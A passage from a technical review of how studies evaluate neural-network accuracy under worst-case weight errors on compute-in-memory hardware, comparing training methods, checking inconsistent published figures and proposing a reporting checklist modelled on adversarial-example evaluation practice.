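| LeNet, MNIST | 7.35 | 18.58 ± 0.80 | 81.58 ± 0.80 | 98.26 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.27 | 63.71 ± 3.76 | 3.71 ± 3.76 | 67.09 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 32.84 ± 17.20 | 2.84 ± 1.20 | 34.84 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.00 | 3.57 ± 3.48 | 3.57 ± 3.48 | 7.41 |

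Each figure is an average over three networks trained from different starting points, and the number after ± is the standard deviation.

New experiments cannot explain the changes. The three averages differ by exactly 63, 60 and 30 points, so their decimals are the same in both papers. New measurements in 2023 would have had about a one in a million chance of matching both decimals of all three averages. The first two digits of LeNet's average are swapped, and the other two averages have lost their first digit. Somebody either introduced mistakes into the table or corrected earlier ones.

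The standard deviation for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also changed, from 17.20 to 1.20. Accuracy cannot be negative, so three accuracies that average 2.84 can have a standard deviation of at most 4.9, which rules out 17.20. The change looks more like a deliberate edit than a typo, but the journal paper doesn't mention a correction. The 2022 paper's proceedings version has the same figures as its preprint, so the change did not come from there. Anyone who wants to use this baseline should first check the journal's final article and any published correction, and ask the researchers if neither settles the matter.

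### Which figures are more likely

The text of the two papers provides evidence for both versions. Both papers describe adversarial training as slightly better than noise injection. The 2022 figures fit this for every network except LeNet, with gaps of 2 to 4 points, but the 2023 figures give gaps of 63 points on ConvNet and 32 on ResNet-18. Both papers also claim that the two training methods help less as networks get deeper. Neither version of the noise-injection column fits this well, but a mixture does. Using 81.58 for LeNet and the 2022 figures for the other three networks gives 81.58, 63.71, 32.84 and 3.57.

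A separate experiment in the journal paper supports the 2023 figures. Yan and colleagues plot worst-case accuracy for bounds up to 0.04 and report that noise injection improves ConvNet by at most 10 points and ResNet-18 by at most 15. The 2022 figures would mean improvements of 59 and 33 points at a bound of 0.03. The 2026 overview by Qin and colleagues gives no figures for noise injection, but it describes methods that raise average accuracy as "surprisingly ineffective" when extended to the worst case, which fits 3.71 per cent better than 63.71 per cent.

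For ConvNet and ResNet-18, the 2023 figures are probably more accurate. A plotted experiment supports them, while the sentence about a slight advantage could have been carried over from the earlier paper. LeNet is harder to judge because the journal paper describes noise injection as effective at bounds up to 0.02 but gives no separate figure for 0.03.

The training method a designer should use depends on which table is right. If the 2022 figures are right, adversarial training has little advantage over noise injection on ConvNet and ResNet-18, and it takes more computation because it searches at every step. It leads by 3.4 points on ConvNet, with a standard error of about 3.1, and by 2.0 points on ResNet-18, with a standard error of about 12.5. If the 2023 figures are right, noise injection does slightly worse than ordinary training on ConvNet, so the designer needs adversarial training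 despite the extra computation. The conclusion is reversed on LeNet, where noise injection does poorly in the 2022 table and fairly well in the 2023 one.

*Toward Robust Neural Network Computation on Emerging Crossbar-based Hardware and Digital Systems* (Shi and Hashimoto, 2024), a conference tutorial from January 2024, listed noise-injection training as the way to improve worst-case performance. This advice makes sense if "worst-case" means the 1st percentile, for which the evidence is much stronger. If it means the absolute minimum, the advice would conflict with the table that Shi had co-written a month earlier, at least for ConvNet.

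### Adversarial training and A-TRICE

Adversarial weight training has produced the best published worst-case accuracies, but they fall quickly as the task gets harder. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, the mean worst-case accuracy is 7.41 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.10 points across three networks, so the training may have worked on one network and failed on the others.

A-TRICE, the method from the journal paper, needs less computation. For each small group of training images, it does the following:

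1. Take one signed-gradient step in the weights to produce a damaged copy of the network, and measure that copy's loss.
2. Add right-censored random noise to the original weights to produce a second copy, and measure its loss.
3. Add the two losses together, with a share α for the first and 1 − α for the second, and use the total to update the undamaged weights.

Yan and colleagues report that A-TRICE raises worst-case accuracy by up to 33 points for ConvNet, 31 for ResNet-18 and 30 for LeNet, compared with training on Gaussian noise.

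The table that compares A-TRICE with right-censored noise alone labels its rows with σd, from 0.00 to 0.40. In the percentile paper, σd is the standard deviation of a device's error, but the labels in this table are probably ten times the bound. The row for 0.30 contains the 1.51 per cent that F-LWC found for ConvNet at a bound of 0.03, and the plots in the same paper as the table end at a bound of 0.04.

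If this reading is correct, the largest gain comes from a bound of 0.01, a third of the usual value. In the row for 0.10, A-TRICE scores 56.05 per cent and right-censored noise alone scores 34.16. Yan and colleagues add that right-censored noise beats Gaussian noise by 12 points on this network, so Gaussian noise scores about 22 per cent, about 34 points below A-TRICE. In the row for 0.30, A-TRICE scores 10.13 per cent, chance level for ten classes.

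The next table puts the published figures for ConvNet at a bound of 0.03 in order, using the same reading of the row labels.

| Training method | Worst-case accuracy found (%) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial weight training | 67.09 |
| Gaussian noise, 2022 figure | 63.71 |
| A-TRICE | 10.13 |
| Right-censored noise | 4.30 |
| Ordinary training, LWC | 4.27 |
| Gaussian noise, 2023 figure | 3.71 |
| Ordinary training, F-LWC | 1.51 |

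A-TRICE is meant to improve on plain Gaussian noise. It is 54 points worse than Gaussian noise with the 2022 figure and 6 points better with the 2023 figure.

The top of the table is also strange, because A-TRICE's accuracy is 57 points lower than adversarial training's. Yan and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because it is a special case of A-TRICE, with α = 1. If so, a well-tuned A-TRICE should do about as well or better, since tuning could always choose α = 1. Part of the reason for the gap may be that the earlier adversarial training ran the full LWC search at each step, while A-TRICE takes a single gradient step. The rows may also not be ten times the bound after all, or the 67.09 may be wrong. A direct comparison on the same trained networks would have answered the question.

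Other researchers would struggle to run that comparison from the paper alone. As described earlier, the printed A-TRICE algorithm uses the surrogate with the wrong sign, so implementing it as written would train the network on helpful errors instead of harmful ones.

### Right-censored noise and TRICE

To generate right-censored noise, a program draws a Gaussian error and replaces any value above a cutoff with the cutoff. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the cutoff is two standard deviations, a draw of 0.27 becomes 0.20, but a draw of −0.27 stays the same. The average of the noise is therefore slightly below zero.

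TRICE trains with this noise and chooses its strength automatically. Compared with training with Gaussian noise, it raised the 1st percentile accuracy by up to 15.42 points on LeNet, 25.09 on the image network VGG-8 and 26.01 on ResNet-18. On the two kinds of ferroelectric memory, which have larger errors at their middle levels, the largest gains for LeNet were 15.61 and 12.34 points.

In the published abstract, Yan and colleagues describe the existing successes of noise injection as "mostly empirical", and they support TRICE with a derivation. For a small error Δ on one weight, they approximate the network's loss as

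a + bΔ + cΔ²/2

where a is the loss without error, b is the slope and c is the curvature. They conclude that a steeper slope reduces the loss of the chips at the 1st percentile. Training with noise whose average is not zero makes the slope steeper, so they look for noise of that kind.

The conclusion about the slope is wrong for bad chips. Suppose the curvature is 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The worst 1 per cent of chips then have a loss above a + 3.3 if the slope is zero and above a + 5.0 if it is 1, so the steeper slope makes them worse. The derivation gives the opposite answer because it treats the Gaussian's density as constant, which is a fair approximation for small errors, but the 1st percentile depends on large ones.

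The average of the noise is also very small, because TRICE's cutoff of two standard deviations changes only 2.3 per cent of draws and moves the average by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. Such a small shift seems unlikely to produce a gain of 26 points.

None of this affects the measured results, but it makes other explanations more important, most obviously unequal tuning. The Gaussian baseline always trains with noise as strong as the device errors in the test, while TRICE searches for the best strength between zero and twice that value. Wan and colleagues found that networks for their chip did best when trained with more noise than the chip had, so matching the training noise to the device errors may not be the best setting for the Gaussian baseline. TRICE also trains three networks at once during its search and continues from the best, while the Gaussian baseline trains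 only one.

Yan and colleagues provide a partial check. For LeNet, they also tested right-censored noise with settings chosen by hand.

| σ of device errors | Gaussian noise (%) | Right-censored, tuned by hand (%) | TRICE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 95.59 | 95.47 | 95.99 |
| 0.20 | 66.04 | 75.47 | 77.82 |
| 0.30 | 23.09 | 28.56 | 38.51 |
| 0.40 | 10.38 | 11.61 | 17.94 |

At σ = 0.30, where TRICE has its largest gain on LeNet, the automatic search accounts for 9.95 of the 15.42 points. At σ = 0.20, TRICE already had most of its gain with settings chosen by hand, but the Gaussian baseline wasn't tuned even by hand. Gaussian noise was not tested with the same automatic search, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the shape of the noise.

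A comparison of noise shapes at σ = 0.25 has a similar gap. Right-censored noise beat the other candidates by at least 8.76 points. In the main results, its lead over Gaussian noise was larger than 8.76 points, so left-censored noise, which has a floor instead of a ceiling, apparently also beat Gaussian noise. The derivation gives no reason to prefer either side, and Yan and colleagues chose the right by experiment.

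The other baseline in that study, CorrectNet, did better than the text suggests. Yan and colleagues write that it improved LeNet's 1st-percentile accuracy by up to 19.94 points, but in their results it rose from 38.15 to 67.70 per cent at σ = 0.15, which is 29.55 points. CorrectNet was also tested on a kind of error that its designers had not used. Their simulations multiply each weight by a random factor, whereas this study added errors that don't depend on the weight.

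### Why the gains cannot be compared

The best-known results of the three training methods look similar in size, but they measure different things.

| Method | Accuracy measured | Gain (points) | Compared with | Network and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight training | Lowest found by a search | 91 | Ordinary training | LeNet, MNIST |
| Adversarial weight training | Lowest found by a search | 7 | Ordinary training | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet |
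| A-TRICE | Lowest found by a search | Up to 33 | Gaussian noise | ConvNet, CIFAR-10 |
| TRICE | 1st percentile | Up to 26 | Gaussian noise | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |

A-TRICE's figure is 7 points better than TRICE's, but the two are not directly comparable because they use different error sets, networks and definitions of a bad chip. In the one direct comparison, on ConvNet's worst-case accuracy, A-TRICE led by about 22 points at the 0.10 level and 6 at the 0.30 level.

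A phrase like "up to 26 points" also gives the gain at the error level most favourable to the new method, where often no network is usable. TRICE's largest gain on LeNet raises 1st-percentile accuracy from 23 to 39 per cent, on a task where an undamaged network scores 99. At σ = 0.10, where the network might still be good enough for a product, the gain is 0.4 points. Reporting both accuracies is more informative than reporting only the difference.

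### Shared simulators and recent training studies

Shared software could remove some of these differences, and several tools are freely available. NeuroSim estimates a chip's area, speed and energy use as well as its accuracy. Version 1.5, from 2025, lets users add noise from statistical models, which they can fit to circuit simulations or to measurements of real chips. CrossSim, from Sandia National Laboratories, simulates programming error, read noise, drift, converters and wire resistance, and lets users supply their own device models. IBM's Analog Hardware Acceleration Kit includes a model of phase-change memory based on measurements, with programming error, read noise and drift. The kit can also train networks with simulated hardware noise.

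All three tools are designed to simulate random errors. A user can repeat a simulation many times and calculate an average or a percentile, but none of the tools includes a search for the most harmful weight error as a standard test. Adding one would not be especially difficult in the IBM kit or CrossSim, because both work with PyTorch, which Yan and colleagues used for their searches.

Using the same simulator does not guarantee the same conditions. Two groups can both use CrossSim but with different device models, weights and numbers of draws. Yan and colleagues took ConvNet's architecture from the NeuroSim work and cite that work for the Monte Carlo procedure, but their ConvNet still had three different accuracies with no hardware error.

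Training studies from 2026 mostly report averages, as Jacobson and colleagues did. Qin and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on average accuracy and cite their own paper on negative feedback training, published in a journal the same year, as an example. The flash-memory model that Feng and colleagues fitted to measurements is a better basis for an error set than an assumed σ, but it has no maximum error to bound a worst-case search.

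Roy and colleagues' study of optical processors comes closest to a proper baseline. They tested all 120 models with the same random draws and searches, so their results can be used to rank the six training methods under one error set. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent for compute-in-memory chips.

### How research on altered images solved the problem

Research on altered images once had a similar problem. Researchers proposed a way to train a robust network, tested it with an attack they had set up themselves, and reported high accuracy. Other researchers then often broke the network with a better attack.

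Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make these tests harder to get wrong. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so testers have nothing to tune. Two are versions of the gradient search APGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using differences between class scores. A third gradient-based attack looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 points.

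RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce and other researchers started later that year, standardised the remaining conditions. On its best-known list for CIFAR-10, an attack can change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. AutoAttack evaluates every network on the list. Many of the trained networks are available to download, so researchers can test a new attack on the same weights as everyone else.

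This standardisation has drawbacks. It encourages researchers to concentrate on the listed limits, although a network that resists changes of 8/255 may still fail when somebody rotates the image. The ranking also excludes some kinds of network, such as those with random calculations, because the standard attacks don't test them reliably. Developers can also tune a network to resist the four known attacks without making it robust in general, so RobustBench accepts results from stronger attacks.

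Most of this would carry over to weight errors, but the attacks would have to be combined differently. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four attacks. This works for images because an attacker can alter each one differently, but it would underestimate a chip's worst-case accuracy, because a chip has the same weight errors for every image. A version for weights would have to measure accuracy on the whole test set under each pattern of weight errors and report the lowest.

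Agreeing on an error set is the bigger obstacle. Image researchers could choose 8/255 by convention, without measuring anything, because all their pictures use the same scale. A limit on weight errors is usually also a claim about hardware, and hardware varies. The percentile paper alone has a different error model for each of its three kinds of memory. Drift also makes the errors depend on time and temperature. A chip maker may have the measurements needed to determine which errors are realistic for its own devices, but it has little reason to publish them, and academic papers often reduce such measurements to a single σ.

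Researchers could still use a standard error set to compare how well training methods tolerate the same errors, even if the set matched no particular chip. To find out how a real accelerator would perform, a designer would need measurements from that accelerator's own memory.

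## What a study should report

Many research groups would have to agree on a common benchmark, but a single group can publish enough information about its result for others to compare it with their own, and most of that information fits on one page.

### Existing guidance

Research on altered images already has a checklist, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They included an item only if it would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations they knew of. The checklist covers changes to a network's input and mentions flipped weight bits only as an example of an attack outside its scope, so it needs some adaptation for hardware error.

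The advice that carries over most directly is to state exactly which changes a network is supposed to withstand. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness is otherwise either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Suppose a study reports a worst-case accuracy of 60 per cent but gives no error set. A critic can always find a larger error that ruins the network, and the researchers can always reply that they never meant errors that large. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey that repeats much of this guidance, gives an example of a complete claim, which specifies what the attacker knows, the type of attack, how changes are measured and the largest change allowed.

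A shorter guide, Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, likens unfair comparisons to claiming that one type of network beats another because it scores 99 per cent on handwritten digits and the other scores 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. He calls this the most common comparison in the literature.

Guidance has not prevented bad evaluations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks that defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though their developers had tried to design attacks against them. Carlini and colleagues had warned that the items in their guidance are "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that following them blindly would probably do harm. A reporting list has the same limits, so a study can complete every item and still be wrong, but the list makes mistakes easier to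 find.

For analogue chips, the nearest equivalent is *AnalogNAS-Bench* (Bessalah, Abdelmoumen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing network designs. It tested a large family of small image networks in IBM's simulator, measuring accuracy without hardware noise, with noise, and after training to tolerate noise. It repeated the noisy measurements after 60 seconds, one hour, 24 hours and 30 days of drift. The median network scored 90.41 per cent without noise and 60.70 per cent with it. Two networks built from the same operations in a different order scored 86.02 and 44.27 per cent with noise, so even a fairly detailed description of a network cannot replace the network itself. None of the benchmark's five accuracy measures is a percentile or a worst case.

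### The reporting list

| What to report | Confusion it prevents | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity, chosen before the main experiments | Readers take a percentile for an absolute minimum | Roy and colleagues |
| The error set as a formula, with units, scale, source and time since programming | Two studies write 0.03 and mean different errors | Carlini and colleagues for the set, Bessalah and colleagues for the time |
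| Accuracy without error and over a range of bounds, with the largest bound that costs at most 5 points | A ranking comes from a bound at which every network fails | Carlini and colleagues for the range, Yan and colleagues for the 5 points |
| The number and distribution of random draws, with an interval for each percentile | A lucky sample looks like a robust network | Roy and colleagues |
| Search settings, restarts, and the images used to search and to score | A weak search looks like a robust network | Carlini and colleagues, Roy and colleagues |
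| The total budget, including tuning | Extra computing time looks like a better method | AttackBench, for attacks on images |
| The effort spent on training and attacking each baseline | Better tuning looks like a better idea | Carlini, in part |
| The number of trained networks, with a result for each | One good training run looks like a good method | Roy and colleagues |
| The trained weights and the harmful error | Nobody can tell a misprint from a finding | Carlini and colleagues for the weights, none for the error |

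Some of these adaptations have no published precedent. Carlini and colleagues did not need to ask for the scale of a bound, because pixel values already share a scale. Time since programming is a standard variable in drift studies, but worst-case studies leave it out. Studies should publish the harmful error because the worst-case papers contain misprints and contradictory tables.

Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the most successful attack separately for each image. This part of the image guidance does not carry over to hardware error, because it would understate a chip's worst-case accuracy.

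Choosing the measure in advance stops researchers from picking whichever one makes the result look best. Roy and colleagues chose theirs before their main experiments, but later found that the large errors on one task were mostly a constant offset in pressure, which has no physical meaning in a closed container. They kept the original measure as the main result and reported a corrected one beside it. The correction lowered the largest ratio of searched to sampled error on that task from 3.10 to 2.15.

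The error set needs a formula because a bare number leaves out the scale. For a chip with 2-bit devices and a write-verify tolerance of 0.06 steps, an adequate statement would be

|eᵢ| ≤ 0.02 × m

where eᵢ is the error on weight i and m is the largest absolute weight in the same layer. The study should add that 0.02 is 0.06 divided by the device's three steps, cite the measurements behind the 0.06, and say how long after programming they still hold. If it also draws random errors, it needs to state their distribution, which a bound does not determine.

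A range of bounds also shows how quickly the worst case deteriorates as tolerances widen. When Roy and colleagues widened all their tolerances eightfold, from a quarter of the standard size to twice the standard size, the average error of random devices grew by a factor of 1.04 to 1.75. The highest error found by search grew by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1, so an engineer who saw only the averages might underestimate the harm from loose tolerances.

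The budget should count every pass over the test set, including passes for settings the researchers tried and abandoned. If LWC needs ten values of its constant c, all ten belong in the total. A study may exclude passes if it lists them. For example, Roy and colleagues say that their search budget excludes the 1,000 random devices that supplied one of the starting points.

Equal effort means trying about as many settings for the baseline as for the new method, attacking both with the same searches, and using the lowest accuracy anyone has found for the baseline. Carlini and colleagues say that if later work reduces a published accuracy of 99 per cent to 80, the original result is wrong and new papers should cite 80. In the journal paper, Yan and colleagues instead kept 4.27 per cent for ConvNet after finding 1.51.

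The number of trained networks limits what a comparison of training methods can show. Roy and colleagues trained five networks per method and task. If one method wins in all five pairs, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The compute-in-memory studies trained three networks per method, so the lowest p-value this test can give is 0.25. A large and consistent gap may still be convincing, but readers need the individual results to judge.

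### Publishing the harmful error

A search produces a list of numbers, one error for each weight. If researchers publish this list with the trained weights, anyone can check the reported accuracy without repeating the search:

1. Compare the largest error with the stated bound, using the scale in the formula.
2. Add the errors to the trained weights.
3. Run the test set through the damaged network once and count the correct answers.

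For ConvNet, the third step would take less than two seconds at the speed reported in 2022. A second pass with the undamaged weights confirms the network's accuracy without hardware error. Processors round slightly differently, so a match to within a few images is good enough.

The list has to contain the error in each weight. A program and its random seed may not reproduce the errors, because one seed can give different draws on different graphics processors, as Roy and colleagues note. The signs of the errors are not enough, because the sizes can vary too. In the worst error that Yan and colleagues found for LeNet, 65 per cent of the weights were either unchanged or changed by the maximum allowed, and the rest changed by amounts in between. The file is small. For ResNet-18, with 11.2 million weights at four bytes each, it would take up about 45 megabytes.

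Carlini and colleagues ask for code and trained models, and mention one group that spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as testing them. Publishing the hardware error that the search found is less work than publishing usable code, and it settles some questions that code would not. It would show whether F-LWC stayed within the bound on ConvNet, and whether noise injection left ConvNet with 63.71 or 3.71 per cent accuracy. The sign mistake in the printed surrogate would also matter much less, because a harmful error is valid however the search found it.

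Other researchers can also start their own searches from the error, so the lowest known accuracy for a network can only fall. They can test the altered network on new images to see how much the search relied on the particular test set, or program the altered weights into a real chip.

A successful check confirms that an error in the stated set can lower accuracy to the reported value. It does not prove that no other error in the set is worse, so a claim that a network is robust still depends on how good the search was.

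### Checks that expose a weak search

Researchers can test a search without knowing the true minimum, because some results show or strongly suggest that something is wrong with the search. The first four checks below adapt advice from Carlini and colleagues, and the last two change it more.

1. A larger bound never gives a higher minimum.
2. The search does at least as well as the best random draw.
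3. Many small steps do at least as well as one large step.
4. Doubling the steps or restarts no longer changes the result.
5. A search with a different surrogate finds nothing lower.
6. At a very large bound, accuracy falls at least as far as a simple swap of the output classes would lower it.

Worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the bound grows, because every error within a bound of 0.01 is also within a bound of 0.03. If a search finds a worst-case accuracy of 20 per cent at 0.01 and 25 per cent at 0.03, it missed a more damaging error at the larger bound. The study should then report 20 per cent at both bounds and look for the cause. The shape of the curve can also reveal mistakes in the program. For example, accuracy that stays flat and then drops suddenly suggests that the program rounds the weights after adding the errors.

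The comparison with random draws is necessary but easy to pass. Weight PGD passed it on ConvNet but missed the errors that LWC and F-LWC found. Evaluators should make this comparison before they use the random draws to start a search, because a search that starts from the worst draw and keeps its best result cannot fail it.

Carlini and colleagues report that restarting an attack from at least ten random points has worked well for images. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a network that scored 18.50 per cent under their standard set of attacks. Running one of those attacks, a random search, from 30 starting points instead of one reduced the score to 7.40 per cent.

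A stable result can still be wrong, because a search may reach the same poor answer every time. If cross-entropy was keeping the accuracy found by weight PGD at chance level, more steps would probably not have lowered it further. The fifth check addresses this problem and matters most after adversarial weight training. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a network only with the attack used to train it. Yan and colleagues tested LeNet this way, with LWC.

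The sixth check uses a harmful error that anyone can construct by hand. The error shifts the weights and biases in the last layer by one class, so that those for class 1 now score class 0, those for class 2 score class 1, and so on, with those for class 0 scoring the last class. Every image the network classified correctly before now gets the wrong class, so the new accuracy is at most 100 per cent minus the old one. No weight changes by more than twice the largest absolute weight in the layer, and the devices can hold all the new values.

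At a bound that large, a search should therefore find an accuracy of at most 14.69 per cent for ConvNet, 4.86 per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 per cent for LeNet. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that accuracy falls to chance level under large changes, but for ResNet-18 chance level is 10 per cent, which is too lenient. If weight PGD still gave 10.00 per cent at this bound, the 4.86 per cent limit would reveal the failure. The check is less informative about small bounds, where the harmful directions are harder to find.

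Finally, the search should succeed on a network already known to be fragile. LWC passes this test on the ordinarily trained LeNet. Without such a result, a high accuracy after robust training could mean that the search does not work.

### The published ConvNet result as a report form

The form below combines what Yan and colleagues published about ConvNet in 2022 with the additions in the journal paper.

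| Field | Published entry | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Lowest accuracy found by search | Nothing |
| Network | ConvNet on CIFAR-10, 4-bit weights and layer inputs, 85.31% without error | Trained weights |
| Error set | Every weight within ±0.03 | Scale of the 0.03, time since programming |
| Source of the bound | 2-bit devices with a tolerance of 0.06 | How 0.06 leads to 0.03, since the formula gives 0.02 |
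| Largest bound that costs at most 5 points | 0.003, where accuracy falls from 86.47% to 82.01% | Which bounds they tried nearby |
| Random draws | 100,000, lowest 60.12% | Distribution within the bound, 1st percentile and its interval |
| LWC | 4.27%, c = 10⁻⁵, learning rate 10⁻⁵, 100 iterations | Meaning of an iteration, restarts, images searched |
| F-LWC | 1.51% | Step size, largest error at the end |
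| Weight PGD | 10.00% | Changes to the original method, number of steps |
| Time in minutes | Draws 2,700, LWC 6.0, F-LWC 3.0, weight PGD 4.2 | Number of processors, whether LWC's time includes finding c |
| Trained networks | Three, with a mean of 4.27% and a standard deviation of 0.33 points | Result for each, and which one the other searches used |
| Noise-injection baseline | 63.71% or 3.71% | Which figure is right, how much tuning |
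| Published files | No link in either paper | Weights, harmful errors, code |

The papers report more than many studies do, including the search constants and running times, but most of the fields they leave open affect what the result means. For example, readers have to work out that each LWC iteration must contain at least 30 steps for any error to reach 0.03.

The number of networks is also unclear. The table that compares search methods gives 4.27 per cent without a spread, and a later table gives 4.27 as the average of three networks. If both tables are right, the first probably contains averages too. The 60.12 per cent from random sampling would then be an average of three minima, which is higher than the lowest accuracy drawn unless the three minima are equal. It could instead be the minimum for a single network.

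A careful summary of the result, given the available information, would be: "The lowest accuracy found for ConvNet with weight errors up to 0.03 is 1.51 per cent, if F-LWC kept to that bound. The scale of the bound is unknown." Publishing the F-LWC error would show whether it kept to the bound, and publishing the trained weights would show how large 0.03 is in each layer. Readers would still need the distribution of the random draws and the tuning effort, which only the researchers can supply.

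### Cost on large networks

Following the whole list looks impractical for large networks. One LWC run for ResNet-18 took 48 hours on ImageNet. Testing ten bounds from ten starting points on each of three trained networks would take 300 runs, or 600 days of computing.

Evaluators can avoid much of this. F-LWC increases the errors gradually, so if it takes one step per pass, the errors after each step give a valid result for the bound reached so far. With a bound of 0.03 and steps of 0.003, the errors are within 0.003 after the first step, within 0.006 after the second, and so on. A single run gives ten points on the curve and requires ten extra passes over the test set. With LWC, an evaluator can multiply the harmful error for 0.03 by a third and measure the accuracy it causes as a result for 0.01. Ten such measurements on ImageNet would take about 23 minutes. A new search at each bound might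 find lower accuracies, but every point is a valid upper limit on the minimum accuracy at its bound.

The evaluator can then run the remaining searches near the bound where accuracy starts to fall. Restarts matter more when the network appears robust than after a search has found a collapse in accuracy. If restarts aren't feasible, the evaluator can still report the result as the lowest accuracy found in one search.

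Thorough testing of small systems already takes little compute. Roy and colleagues' main round of experiments, 312 jobs with several sets of tolerances, took about 8.8 hours of GPU time. However, they had only 32 tolerances to search and much smaller models.

### Confidential data

Chip makers may refuse to publish how large their device errors are. A study can reduce this problem by plotting worst-case accuracy against a range of error bounds, because the curve describes the network and contains no data about any particular chip. A manufacturer whose devices stay within 0.002 of full scale can then find the accuracy at that bound without disclosing the bound. This works if one bound describes all the devices. The curve is less useful where errors depend on the stored value or share a cause, because it would then need to be computed with the same pattern of errors as the manufacturer's devices.

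If the trained weights are confidential, publishing the harmful error achieves little because nobody outside the company can apply it. The company could let an outside laboratory run the check under a confidentiality agreement and publish the outcome. It could also run the same search on a public network and publish those files, which would let others judge the search but not the product. Neither option is as good as publishing the weights. Croce and colleagues similarly re-evaluate submitted networks themselves, so that a published score does not depend only on the people who trained the network.

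Security is a weaker reason for secrecy, because an attacker who can rewrite the weights does not need an error that stays within the bound.

### Tuning to a fixed test

Researchers can tune attacks, as well as networks, to a standard test. Croce and colleagues note that some new attacks may already be overfitted to two public networks because so many researchers test on them. The same could happen if every study of device variation reported F-LWC at a bound of 0.03.

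They treat the standard result as provisional. The software raises a flag when its result may be unreliable, for example when a search without gradients does much better than the searches that use them. They then run further attacks designed for that network and invite others to do the same. If any attack finds a lower accuracy, the public table shows it in a separate column. Outside contributions cannot be the only safeguard. An earlier site, RobustML, relied on them entirely and received too few.

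This problem affects the reporting list less because the list doesn't prescribe a particular search or bound. However, this makes results harder to rank, since two complete reports may still use different error sets. A sensible compromise is for every study to run one common search at a few common bounds, plus whatever search the researchers think will do the most harm to their own network.

### Disagreement over the quantity

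Carlini and colleagues give a reason to search for the worst-case error that does not involve an attacker, and it may matter even to readers who, like Qin and colleagues, prefer the 1st percentile because no factory will ever produce the worst case. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion. If a determined search also finds no failure, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not cause one. The argument does not apply if the search finds a failure.

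Studies can report both the percentile and the minimum without settling the dispute over which is better. Roy and colleagues recommend this for optical hardware, using random testing to estimate how often errors exceed a limit and search to show how large they can be. For ConvNet, 10,000 draws would take four and a half hours, while F-LWC took three minutes, so researchers who prefer the percentile have little reason to leave out the search. Adding the percentile takes more work for those who prefer the minimum, but 300 draws give a cautious lower limit on the 1st percentile in about eight minutes.

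The largest bound on hardware error that lowers worst-case accuracy by at most 5 percentage points may be the most useful single number for both sides. It comes from a worst-case search, but a hardware designer can use it as a target, unlike a worst-case accuracy of zero. A better search may reduce this bound.

### A minimal and a full version

A small group can cover the essentials in an afternoon. A manufacturer making a safety claim needs to report much more, and some of it requires hardware.

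| Item | Small budget | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Error set | Formula, scale and cited source | Measurements from the actual chip, including drift, temperature and correlation |
| Random draws | 300, with the lowest accuracy | Enough for the failure rate claimed, such as 31,500 without a failure for ISO 26262 level D |
| Search | F-LWC with two different surrogates, scored after every step | Several kinds of search, including one not used in training, each from at least ten starting points |
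| Checks | Larger bounds, best random draw, a known fragile network | All the checks above, repeated by an outside team |
| Images | One set to search, another to score | The same, with separate results for the most important kinds of image |
| Trained networks | Three or more when comparing training methods, otherwise one | The exact weights that will go into the product |
| Files | Trained weights and harmful error | The same, given at least to the assessor |
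| Hardware | None | Harmful error programmed into a chip, and an accuracy test of every chip sold |

For ConvNet, the small version would take about 14 minutes per network, or roughly 45 minutes for three, at the speeds reported in 2022. Tuning and checks would add to this. The small version is enough to show that a network is fragile. If the search finds nothing harmful, the study should say only that it found nothing harmful, and give the budget.

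Additional training runs matter less for a safety claim, because a car or medical device runs one particular set of weights, and a method that works on average may have failed for that set. The manufacturer should fix the lowest acceptable accuracy before testing, so that it isn't tempted to choose a limit the network has already met. Without a useful certified lower bound on accuracy for large networks, the case for safety has to combine measured error rates, a search that failed to find a collapse, and a test of each chip.
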